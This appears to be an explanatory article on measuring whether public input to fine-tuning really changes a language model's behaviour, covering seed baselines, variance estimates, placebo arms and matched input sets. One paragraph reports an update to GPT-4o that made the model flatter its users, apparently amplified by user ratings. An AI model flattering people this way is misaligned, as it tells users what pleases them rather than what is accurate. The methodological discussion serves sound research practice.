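# Telling the effect of changed public input from training and sampling noise in fine-tuned models

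## The question a retraining experiment answers

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and adjusts how it answers questions, what it refuses, and what tone it takes. Developers have mostly chosen the material for this stage themselves, but a few have asked the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they believe to be the first language model fine-tuned on principles that members of the public proposed and voted on. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked model answers, which the company used to revise its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

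A developer who has done this may claim that its model now behaves differently because the public said something different. The claim needs testing because a developer can ask people for their views without acting on them. *Living constitutions* (2026) makes this distinction using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, on whose middle rungs those in power consult citizens but have no duty to follow them. An experiment can show whether the public's input affected the model's behaviour, though it cannot settle who ought to hold power over the model. The direct test is to train the model again with different input and compare the results, but this is difficult because two models trained on identical input also differ.

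### Why two released models cannot settle it

A revised document is weak evidence that the model has changed. OpenAI adopted some of the changes from its consultation, deferred others and set others aside, but these decisions concerned only the text of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training may lag behind the document, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

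Comparing a model from before the consultation with one from after does not isolate the effect of public input if the models also differ in other ways. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports a similar comparison across OpenAI's releases, using 596 prompts. Compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. This is a useful record of progress, but it cannot show how much of the 17-point rise, if any, came from the public, because the two models had different training. The Spec had also changed since OpenAI trained GPT-4o, and Guo and Wolfe expected some rise for that reason alone.

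Smaller updates have the same problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and that the company began to withdraw within days. The company often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model. This update included a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data, among other things, and each had looked beneficial alone. The ratings were a form of public input, and the company thought they had likely amplified the flattery, but with so many changes made at once it could offer only an "early assessment" of the cause.

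*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) advises teams to run their best few settings with several seeds and take advantage of a lucky result. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and so fixes choices such as the order of the training data. This is sound engineering, but it means that a released model may be the best of several tries. Two releases with no planned difference except the public's input could therefore also differ because one team had better luck or made more attempts.

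### How public input reaches the model

What the public says has to be turned into principles, ratings or preference pairs that training can use. The result is called the input set.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, who contributed 1,127 statements on the online platform Polis and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. To choose among these, the team sorted participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns. They then estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a given statement and multiplied these probabilities to score it, so a statement that one group disliked scored low even if other groups liked it. Finally, they merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful", for example, to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

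Ratings can be turned into training data in fewer steps. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used an existing dataset in which people had scored several answers to the same message. Wherever one answer scored higher than another, the prompt and the two answers became a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A panel of 145 raters yielded 5,737 pairs.

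Developers can then train the model further with several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model prompts with good answers and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs in two steps. The developer first trains a separate model, called a reward model, to rate the quality of any answer with a single number that agrees with the human preferences. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point.

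Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, by reducing the quantity

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta(m - m_0)}\big)$$

for each pair. Here $m$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to give the preferred answer than the rejected one, $m_0$ is the same figure for a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The quantity shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred answer by more than it did at the start.

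In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. A model then picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and these picks replace human preferences in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues therefore needed sentences that begin "Choose the response that".

Any of these methods can change all of a model's weights or only a few. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, alongside them. This takes much less compute, which matters to anyone who has to train the same model many times. The adapters start from partly random values, so the seed affects the result here too.

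A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At zero it always picks the most likely one, and at higher settings the same question can get a different answer each time. An AI judge is a second language model that grades the finished model's answers. Guo and Wolfe had GPT-5 Thinking grade each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7 and counted a median of 6 or 7 as compliant.

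### Training again with one thing changed

Counterfactual retraining means training a model again with one thing changed, to see the effect of that change. Researchers who study training data have long treated it as the standard. *f-INE* (2025) describes the common version, leave-one-out retraining, which means removing a single item from the dataset and training again.

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) describes a strictly controlled comparison of 32 small language models, trained from scratch under four conditions with eight seeds each. Within a seed, the models were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one of the 256 rows of text in that step's batch differed between conditions. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage of prose predicted it better than models that had not, on all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no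 longer detect a difference. For public input, the effect that matters is the one on the finished model, and even a change that certainly entered training may have no effect that lasts that long.

The same idea applies to an input set, and Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Suppose, in an example whose details and numbers are all invented, that a developer runs an assistant for a town, using principles the developer wrote. A citizens' panel asks that the assistant give both sides of contested local questions, such as whether to close the high street to cars. The developer adds a principle saying so and trains the model again, changing nothing else. It then puts the same 400 contested local questions to both models and counts how many each answers with both sides. The model trained on the old input set does so for 42% of them, or 168 questions,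 and the model trained on the new one for 47%, or 188. The comparison leaves open whether a difference of 5 points, or 20 questions, is enough to say that the panel changed the assistant.

### What a score is made of

A run is one complete execution of the training under study, and it produces one model. The run score is that model's measured value on one behaviour, here 42% or 47%. It helps to write each run score as a sum.

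run score = average + effect of the input set + panel-draw variation + run-to-run deviation + answer-sampling noise

The average is what this recipe (the starting model, training method and settings) would score under the old input set if the developer could train and test it endlessly. Both models share this average, so subtracting 42 from 47 removes it.

The effect of the input set is the average amount the new input adds across all the panels the developer might have drawn from the same public. It is zero by definition for a model trained on the old input.

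Panel-draw variation comes from which residents happened to be selected. Another forty residents might have asked for both sides only on planning matters, worded the request so that the model learned it less well, or never raised it. Sana and colleagues chose their 145 raters by a lottery over many possible panels, all meeting the same demographic quotas, and trained on a single draw. They note that averaging over several independently drawn panels could reduce the resulting variance.

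Run-to-run deviation is the difference between a run's result and the typical result for the same input set and recipe. It comes from the order of the data, the adapters' starting values and hardware rounding errors, and it can be large. Across 20 runs of one procedure in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

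Answer-sampling noise arises after training. At a temperature above zero, the same model may give both sides of the high-street question on one run and only one side on the next, so asking the 400 questions again would produce a slightly different percentage. An AI judge can add similar noise by grading the same answer differently on a second reading, and for simplicity this is included in the sum as answer-sampling noise.

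Sums like this are standard in the statistics of measurement. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used one to separate the effects of seeds, test items and evaluation noise for small agents in a grid world, and *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) lists similar sources of variation for language models. Both account for the choice of test items. The town's sum has no such term because both models face the same 400 questions, and as Reveron-Fonseca points out, the difficulty of a shared set of items cancels in a comparison. The developer would need the term to draw conclusions about contested local questions in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) accordingly separates the variance due to the questions from the variance due to the model's sampled answers.

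### Three claims that need different evidence

The developer with the 42% and 47% results could be making any of three claims, and each requires ruling out more alternative explanations than the one before.

- These two models differ. Only answer-sampling noise stands in the way, and the developer can reduce it by putting the questions to both models again and averaging. For someone deciding which of two finished models to use, this may be all that matters.
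- This input set changes behaviour under this recipe. Now run-to-run deviation is in the way as well, and no amount of further questioning removes it, because a model that came out of training unusually balanced will go on being so. The developer has to train several models on each input set.
- Input from this public changes behaviour. This has to hold for panels that never met, so the developer needs input sets from several panels, with training runs on each.

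Suppose that the whole gap came from one term. The table shows which claims would then be true.

| Source of the 5 points | The two models differ | This input set changes behaviour | Input from this public changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the input set | yes | yes | yes |
| Panel-draw variation | yes | yes | no |
| Run-to-run deviation | yes | no | no |
| Answer-sampling noise | no | no | no |

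In practice, the terms combine and can offset each other. A 9-point effect offset by 4 points of training noise would produce the same 47%, so a small gap doesn't prove that the effect is small.

The words "under this recipe" also limit the claims. Sana and colleagues compared models trained on differently chosen raters and found that the gaps between them grew with model size, so a result from a small model may not carry over to the one the public uses. A developer that tests its panel's principle with LoRA adapters and then releases a model with all its weights retrained has tested a slightly different recipe from the one behind the released model.

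Most public statements about participation make the claim about the public, but a single pair of models with one score each cannot reliably support even the claim that the two models differ. To believe the 5-point difference, we first need to know how much scores vary when the input stays the same. If six models trained on the old input set all score between 41% and 43%, then 47% is hard to attribute to chance. If they range from 38% to 49%, the old principles alone could have produced a score of 47%.

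## Measuring how much identical training runs differ

To measure how much scores vary when the input stays the same, the town's developer can train on the old principles several times, changing only the seeds. The seed baseline is the part of the resulting spread in scores that comes from training rather than from answer-sampling noise.

Fine-tuning on public input often has several stages, each with its own random choices. A developer who repeats only the last stage may underestimate how much identical training runs differ.

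### What chance decides at each stage

Suppose the developer uses Constitutional AI, including its reinforcement learning step, and trains LoRA adapters. Chance enters in seven places.

| Where chance enters | What differs from run to run | How to vary it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written feedback | How the AI model rewords answers, and which of two similar answers it picks | Generate all the feedback again with a new seed |
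| Reward model training | The reward model's starting values and the order of its preference pairs | Train a new reward model with a new seed |
| Adapter initialisation | The adapters' random starting values | Set a new seed before creating the adapters |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and which come last | Set a new seed for the shuffle |
| Dropout | Which of the network's internal values the software switches off at each step | Set a new seed for the training loop |
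| GPU arithmetic | Rounding errors in the last digits | No seed controls it, so simply run again |
| Answers sampled during reinforcement learning | The answers that the model writes and the reward model scores | Set a new seed for the sampling software |

Simpler recipes have fewer sources of randomness. Direct preference optimisation has no reward model and samples no answers during training, and many recipes set dropout to zero. An adapter usually consists of two matrices, one starting at random values and the other at zero. Their product is zero at the start, so every run gives the same answers before its first update, and all the differences develop during training.

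GPU arithmetic can differ between identical runs because computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs do many additions at once, and some software lets the order vary to save time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that the output of one operation in cuDNN, a widely used GPU library, varied by 0.003%. The library has a mode that removes this variation but is about 15% slower.

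Some set-ups have no noise between runs that use the same seed. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, a blogger describes training a 163-million-parameter language model twice with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart. The weights were identical to the last bit. In a separate fine-tuning project, the same blogger had needed extra settings to get repeatable results. A developer can check for this noise by running the recipe twice with every seed unchanged and comparing the weights. If they match, any differences between later runs of the same recipe come from the seeds alone.

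### How training amplifies small differences

Summers and Dinneen found that a rounding error made training runs differ about as much as a new set of starting weights did. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 models for each. The models were right about 90% of the time. They measured the spread between runs with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a run and the average.

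| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
| Random changes to the training images | 0.23 |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |

They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They changed a single weight in the network by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the two models still differed, though both were close to 90% accuracy again. Across 100 runs that differed only by a change of this kind, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points.

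This happens because each training step starts from the result of the step before. A tiny difference in the weights slightly changes the model's errors on the next batch, which changes the next adjustment, and the differences can build up over thousands of steps. When Summers and Dinneen made the same tiny change to models with a single layer, the final predictions were identical, but adding one more layer produced the instability.

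It follows that fixing some of the seeds may remove very little of the noise. If the four sources in the table acted independently and their effects simply added up, the combined standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{0.23^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.23^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.47$$

points, but Summers and Dinneen measured 0.26. Any one source seems to be enough to set off most of the instability. Starting the randomness later doesn't help much either. When they kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let chance in, the final models varied almost as much as before.

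Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern for language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained 300-million-parameter models from scratch, five for each condition, and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when they varied the seeds for both the starting weights and the data order, 0.0076 when they varied only the starting weights, and 0.0072 when they varied only the data order. Kim and colleagues read this as agreeing with the earlier work. But five runs give only a rough estimate. The true value for the 0.0082 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.024, so these results don't rule out that the two sources add up.

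The blogger's results suggest the opposite. By the standard formula (given below), the losses listed in the post have a standard deviation of 0.0190 when everything varied, 0.0085 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0061 when only the randomness after that point varied. (The post gives 0.0155, 0.0121 and 0.0087 because the blogger divided the sum of the squared deviations by three in the first case and did not divide it in the other two.) With three runs per condition, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Since the evidence is mixed, it is safer to vary everything.

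None of these experiments fine-tuned a large language model. The Greek study described below suggests that fine-tuning runs aren't always more alike, even though fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and usually changes it much less.

### Estimating the seed baseline

The procedure is simple, although the training can be expensive.

1. Train the unchanged arm several times, with the same input set, starting model, settings and code.
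2. In each run, use a new seed at every stage that the claim covers, and write the seeds down.
3. Put the same questions to every model in the same way. Keep every run, including any that look broken, unless a rule written in advance says otherwise and applies to both arms.
4. Plot all the run scores.
5. Compute their standard deviation.
6. Subtract the variance due to answer sampling.

For $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation is

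$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The square of the standard deviation is the variance. Dividing by $n-1$ rather than $n$ corrects for the runs lying closer to their own average than to the true one. With three runs, dividing by $n$ would make the standard deviation 18% smaller.

Suppose the town's developer trains eight models on the old principles and they score 38%, 39%, 40%, 41%, 42%, 44%, 45% and 47%. The average is 42%. The squared deviations total 68, so the variance is 68/7, or about 9.7, and the standard deviation is about 3.1 points. Of the 28 pairs of models, 10 differ by at least 5 points. The developer's original result, 42% against 47%, could therefore easily have come from two models trained on the same principles.

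Part of this spread is answer-sampling noise. To measure that part, the developer puts the 400 questions to each model again and sees how much its score moves. Say that repeated scores from one model have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and so a variance of 2.25. Variances can be subtracted, while standard deviations can't, so the part due to training is

$$\sqrt{9.7 - 2.25} \approx 2.7$$

points. This is the town's seed baseline. If the developer compares models that have each answered the questions only once, both kinds of noise are present and the relevant figure is still 3.1.

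With few runs, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative number. The differences due to training are then too small to see behind the answer-sampling noise, but they aren't necessarily zero. If the models answer at temperature zero and the grading is repeatable, there is no noise to subtract.

#### How far to trust the estimate

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself uncertain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value runs from

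$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values come from a standard table, the chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In practice, the developer only has to multiply the estimate by two numbers.

| Runs | Multiply the estimate by | Interval for an estimate of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 1.6 to 18.9 |
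| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.04 | 2.0 to 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

Three runs can be enough to show that noise is a problem, but they are too few to show that it is small. Even with eight runs, the town's estimate is 3.1 points, but the true value could be anywhere from 2.1 to 6.3.

#### Noise that belongs to particular questions

Two models can score differently on the town's 400 questions and still be equally balanced in general. They may differ on only a few borderline questions, and the gap might vanish or reverse on another 400. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that this kind of chance difference accounts for most of the variation in accuracy between runs of some standard image classifiers. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 classifier and split the test images into two halves.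 Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across the runs, but the quarter that did best on the first half averaged only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second.

Jordan also gave a formula for removing this kind of noise. In the town's terms, with $q$ questions, it is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{q}{q-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{q^2}\sum_{i=1}^{q} v_i\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the run scores and $v_i$ is the variance, across runs, of the result on question $i$ alone. The sum is what the variance would be if the runs varied independently on each question. Anything beyond that means that some runs do better across the board. For the image classifiers, the formula reduced the standard deviation from 0.15 points to 0.03.

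Fine-tuned language models gave less consistent results. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which the correction cut to 0.21. For the larger model it fell only from 2.24 to 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Training settings also affected the variance. Doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, raised the image classifiers' corrected variance about fivefold. A developer therefore can't safely reuse a seed baseline from another model or training recipe.

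Jordan also found that runs differed more on test images unlike the training images. The corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. If the town's questions are unlike most of the fine-tuning data, its models may vary more on them than on routine requests, although a result about sketches may not carry over to language.

The correction helps show whether runs differ in their general tendency to give both sides. Using the smaller, corrected figure to test whether the new principles raised the score would be a mistake, because runs also vary on individual questions, and that variation affects the comparison even though both arms answer the same 400 questions.

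### Reseeding every stage the claim covers

Setting a random seed doesn't guarantee that every part of the training software uses it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, tested a more efficient design for models that take both images and text. They trained their main versions with three seeds each and reported the standard deviations. In an appendix, they explain that the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the shuffling of the 665,000 training examples, so all three runs of each version saw the data in the same order.

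Liu and Wu call their standard deviations a lower bound and suggest fixing this with one line of code that sets all the seeds together just before training starts. They expected this to widen the spread only modestly, which is plausible given how much variation Summers and Dinneen got from any single source.

A shared shuffle can also bias the average of the three runs, which the standard deviation doesn't show. If the data order happens to favour a behaviour, it may do so in all three runs, and training more models in the same order won't remove the bias. To catch a shared shuffle, a developer can record which examples appear in the first few batches of each run and check that they differ.

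The problem could be worse when runs share a whole stage. Suppose the town's developer generates the AI-written feedback once, trains one reward model on it, and then repeats only the reinforcement learning, eight times. Suppose also that luck in the feedback and reward model shifts the final score by about 3 points, and luck in the reinforcement learning by about 2. The eight scores will have a standard deviation of about 2, and the developer may conclude that their average is accurate to within about $2/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.7 points. All eight models share one reward model, however, so the real uncertainty is

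$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{2^2}{8}} \approx 3.1$$

points, more than four times as large. Even a thousand more runs of reinforcement learning would leave it at 3.

Whether runs can share a stage depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is only that reinforcement learning with one particular reward model has some effect, all the runs should use that reward model. If the claim is that the new principles changed the assistant, each run needs its own feedback and its own reward model, because the principles affect the assistant through both. A developer without the resources for that could train, say, four reward models and run reinforcement learning twice with each, which gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributes to the differences between runs.

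None of the studies in this section measured how much results vary because of AI-written feedback, reward model training, direct preference optimisation, or the answers sampled in reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues measured training from scratch, the Greek seed comparison covered supervised fine-tuning, and Jordan's BERT experiments were about classification.

There is reason to expect some of these to matter. In supervised fine-tuning, the training examples stay the same even if two runs drift apart. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so once two runs start answering differently, they also learn from different data. Reward models could add to this, because two that agree on the preference pairs may score unfamiliar answers differently, and reinforcement learning pushes each language model towards the answers its reward model scores highly. These are arguments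 rather than measurements, so a developer who uses these methods has to measure the noise in its own pipeline.

### The Greek fine-tuning study

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a team that measured its seed baseline late. The team was fine-tuning language models to write out their reasoning in Greek when the question was in Greek. Accuracy had barely changed, and for several weeks the team treated this as a problem with the training data and built five more datasets before retraining one configuration with different seeds.

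The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active at a time, and it was trained with LoRA. The seed set the adapters' starting values and the data order. Each trained model answered the same 1,000 Greek questions on mathematics, commonsense and logic at temperature zero, so answer sampling added nothing to the spread.

| What the team measured | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
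|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores covered a range of 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference between datasets and recipes that the team had been interpreting was smaller than that range, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down. One was an apparent benefit from choosing the best-structured training examples. Training on 15,607 selected examples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the same number picked at random.

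With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even this interval may be unreliable, because it assumes normally distributed scores and these don't look normal. Two are almost equal and one is far below, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. If some runs fail and the rest agree closely, a standard deviation of 4.4 describes neither group well. That is a good reason to plot the runs first, although three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

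Part of the seed 43 run's lower accuracy may reflect a failure to follow the answer format rather than worse reasoning. The prompt asked for the answer on a final line in a set form, and the model left that line out 41% of the time.

Other behaviours hardly varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically 132, 148 and 152 words long. Kirouane and Petrocheilos consider the lengths better evidence of stability, because the Greek share was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. Both behaviours also differed greatly from those of the original model, which did not reason in Greek on any of the 1,000 questions and typically used about 1,000 words. Three runs are plenty to establish effects of that size, but they provide very little evidence about a 5-point change in accuracy.

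The town's developer can't tell in advance how much "gives both sides" will vary between training runs that differ only in seed. The behaviour partly involves following an instruction about the form of an answer, which was among the least stable things measured in the Greek study. The developer therefore needs a separate seed baseline for each behaviour it reports.

#### An effect that survived

One accuracy effect held up. Half of the Greek training data contained no written-out reasoning. Six models trained only on the other half averaged 73.6, while nine that went on to a second phase including the examples without reasoning averaged 66.7. The 6.9-point gap is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, but it is much more convincing than a gap between two models because it rests on 15 separately trained models (which Kirouane and Petrocheilos call arms). The models trained only on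 reasoning scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings between the two groups. If the training recipe had no effect, randomly shuffling the recipe labels among the 15 models would produce a gap this large with a probability of 0.0008.

They acknowledge that they had not planned the 15 models as an experiment, and that the models used different versions of the training data, unevenly spread between the two groups. When they shuffled labels only among models with the same version, only 16 arrangements were possible. The real one ranked second, giving a p-value of 0.125. The lowest possible p-value was 0.0625, so this test could not have met the usual 5% standard. On a second model, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS, the order was reversed, at 62.5 against 68.1, but each recipe was run only once. The effect is well supported for the Qwen model but not settled, and a new experiment with the data versions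 balanced between the groups would be a much better test.

The team later used reinforcement learning to fix the format problem in one of its released Qwen models. The share of answers missing the requested line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while it stayed flat in a control trained with random rewards. This is good evidence that the rewards improved that model. But the share had ranged from 3% to 41% across the models in the seed comparison, so the improvement might have been much larger or smaller in another of them.

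### When equal scores hide different answers

Models can behave differently even when the seed baseline is small. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, compared individual answers as well as averages. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. For every pair of seeds, they counted how often the two models gave the same answer.

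On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two models typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Accuracy varied so little because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.83 points and the models disagreed on 21% of the items. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers also had similar accuracies, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, but two of them disagreed on nearly 11% of the pictures.

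The standard deviations in this study ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another, though every task used the same starting model and the same five seeds. Tasks with more training data tended to vary less, but the link was weak. Bui and colleagues caution that five seeds and one model are a narrow basis for general conclusions. Nearly all their tasks also had a fixed set of possible answers, unlike an assistant's open-ended replies.

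In the town's case, examples can mislead even when averages don't. Two models trained on the old principles might each give both sides on 168 of the 400 questions, but not on the same 168. If they disagreed on 10% of the questions, the first model would give one side and the second would give both on 20 questions. A developer could fill a report with such pairs of answers, perhaps including the one about closing the high street, and attribute the differences to the panel when only the seed had changed.

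Looking at each question across all the runs is more informative. If the assistant gives both sides on the high street in one of eight runs with the old principles and in seven of eight with the new ones, that is much stronger evidence than a single before-and-after pair. But a developer who searches 400 questions may still find an occasional gap of that size by chance.

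## Building input sets that differ only in what is being tested

The town's developer has now found that two models trained on the same principles can easily differ by 5 points. Training several models in each arm (all the runs that share an input set) and comparing the averages reduces this problem, but it doesn't show why the averages differ. If the new input set is longer than the old one, was worded by a different person, or led to more training, any of these differences could have moved the score. So the developer has to decide exactly what to change and keep everything else the same.

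### Choosing what to change

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that "the influence" of a training example has no single meaning. It can mean the effect of removing the example or of giving it more weight, and the model can be fully retrained or given a small local update. Each combination corresponds to a different counterfactual question, so two methods can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong. The effect of public input is ambiguous in the same way, because there are at least five ways to change the input.

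| Change | In the town | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the public's principles for the developer's | Train one arm on the panel's list and the other on the developer's | Does it matter whose list the developer used? |
| Drop one group's contributions | Leave out everything that renters said | Did this group's input matter, given what everyone else said? |
| Reverse one principle | Ask for the stronger side only, instead of both sides | Does the model follow what the principle asks for? |
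| Vary the public's share in steps | Take 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the preference pairs from the panel | Does more public input produce more of the behaviour? |
| Draw a second panel | Start again with another forty residents | Would other members of the same public have had the same effect? |

Swapping whole lists of principles comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether the public changed a model, but it also changes the most at once. Two lists can differ in length, subject and wording as well as in who wrote them, and a difference between the models doesn't show which principle caused it.

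The effect of dropping one group's input depends on what the other groups said. If renters and homeowners both asked the model to present both sides of an issue, leaving out either group alone may change nothing, even though leaving out both would. A null result from dropping the renters therefore doesn't show that the renters' input was ignored.

Reversing a principle makes a well-controlled test because the two input sets have the same length and subject. But nobody proposed the reversed principle, so the gap between the two arms overstates the panel's effect. If models average 42% without the principle, 47% with it and 36% with its reverse, the panel's principle added 5 points, not the 11 that separate the two arms. The developer needs a third arm without the principle to measure that effect.

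Increasing the panel's share in steps works best with ratings or preference pairs, because the developer can replace some of its own data with the panel's and keep the total constant. A score that rises at every step is stronger evidence against chance than a single difference in scores, but the rise could still come from something other than what is being tested. If the panel preferred longer answers, for example, the average length of the preferred answers would also rise with the panel's share.

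### Placebo arms

Any change to an input set also changes things that nobody meant to test, such as phrasing or the amount of material. These unintended changes can shift the score in the same direction in every run, so averaging over seeds doesn't remove their effect. The seed baseline doesn't include this effect either, because all its runs use the same input. A placebo arm measures this effect. The developer alters the input set in a way that should not change the behaviour, trains as usual, and sees how far the score moves.

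**Paraphrased principles.** The developer rewrites the old principles in other words and trains on those. If the paraphrase averages 45% where the original averaged 42%, over enough runs to make chance negligible, then rewording alone can move the score by 3 points. A 5-point change from a new principle, which also brings new wording, is then much weaker evidence that its content had an effect. One paraphrase may be unusual, so it is better to write several and see how widely their averages spread. The developer can also paraphrase the new principle, which should preserve its effect. If the 5 points vanish when "gives both sides" becomes "sets out the main arguments for and against", they came from the phrase rather than from what it requests. Someone who hasn't seen any results should check beforehand that the paraphrases mean the same thing.

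If 20 of a panel's 40 members are renters, leaving them out also halves the material. Leaving out 20 members at random halves it too, without favouring either group. Leaving out the renters has an effect beyond the loss of material only if it changes the model more than leaving out random members does.

**Shuffled group labels.** Some pipelines use people's groups in the calculation, as Huang and colleagues did when they scored statements by their support in each opinion group. The developer keeps every person and contribution, reassigns the group labels at random, and runs the same pipeline. The groups keep their sizes but no longer reflect opinions. The developer should shuffle labels by person rather than by statement, because one person's statements tend to agree with each other, and scattering them would make the fake groups more alike than any real groups would be.

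An effect that exceeds the seed baseline but not the placebos shows that the input set changed the model. It doesn't show that the change had anything to do with what the public asked for. Placebo arms also need repeated runs, because the result of a single run varies by chance and could make a real effect look too small or too large by comparison.

The experiment by Sana and colleagues lacked two placebos that would help explain its result. They compared models trained on a demographically balanced panel of 145 raters, on a ready-made representative subset of 230, and on the full pool of 1,394. The full pool was used for two models, one with weights that favoured under-represented people and one without. An AI judge ranked both small-subset models above both full-pool models. The reason may be representativeness or something about training on fewer people. An arm trained on 145 raters picked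 at random from the pool, with no quotas, would help to separate these explanations, and shuffling the weights among raters would do the same for the weighted arm.

### What to match

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and length of items | One arm has more to learn from, or learns to write longer answers | Trim the larger set at random, or add filler to the smaller |
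| Prompts | The arms learn about different subjects | Have both groups judge the same answers to the same questions |
| Optimiser steps | One model gets more adjustments to its weights | Train both for the same number of steps |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | Settings tuned for one arm may suit the other badly | Tune them on both arms equally, or on neither, then fix them |
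| Size of the weight change | One model has simply moved further from the starting model | Measure it, and retrain for fewer steps if needed |

The town's new input set has one more principle than the old one. The two sets would match in size if the old one were given a filler principle of the same length as the extra one but on an unrelated subject, such as "Choose the response that writes dates with the day first".

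Differences in prompts are easy to overlook with preference data. If panel members rate answers from their own conversations, choosing different people changes the topics as well as the preferences. A model might become more balanced because its raters talked more about local politics, regardless of which answers they preferred.

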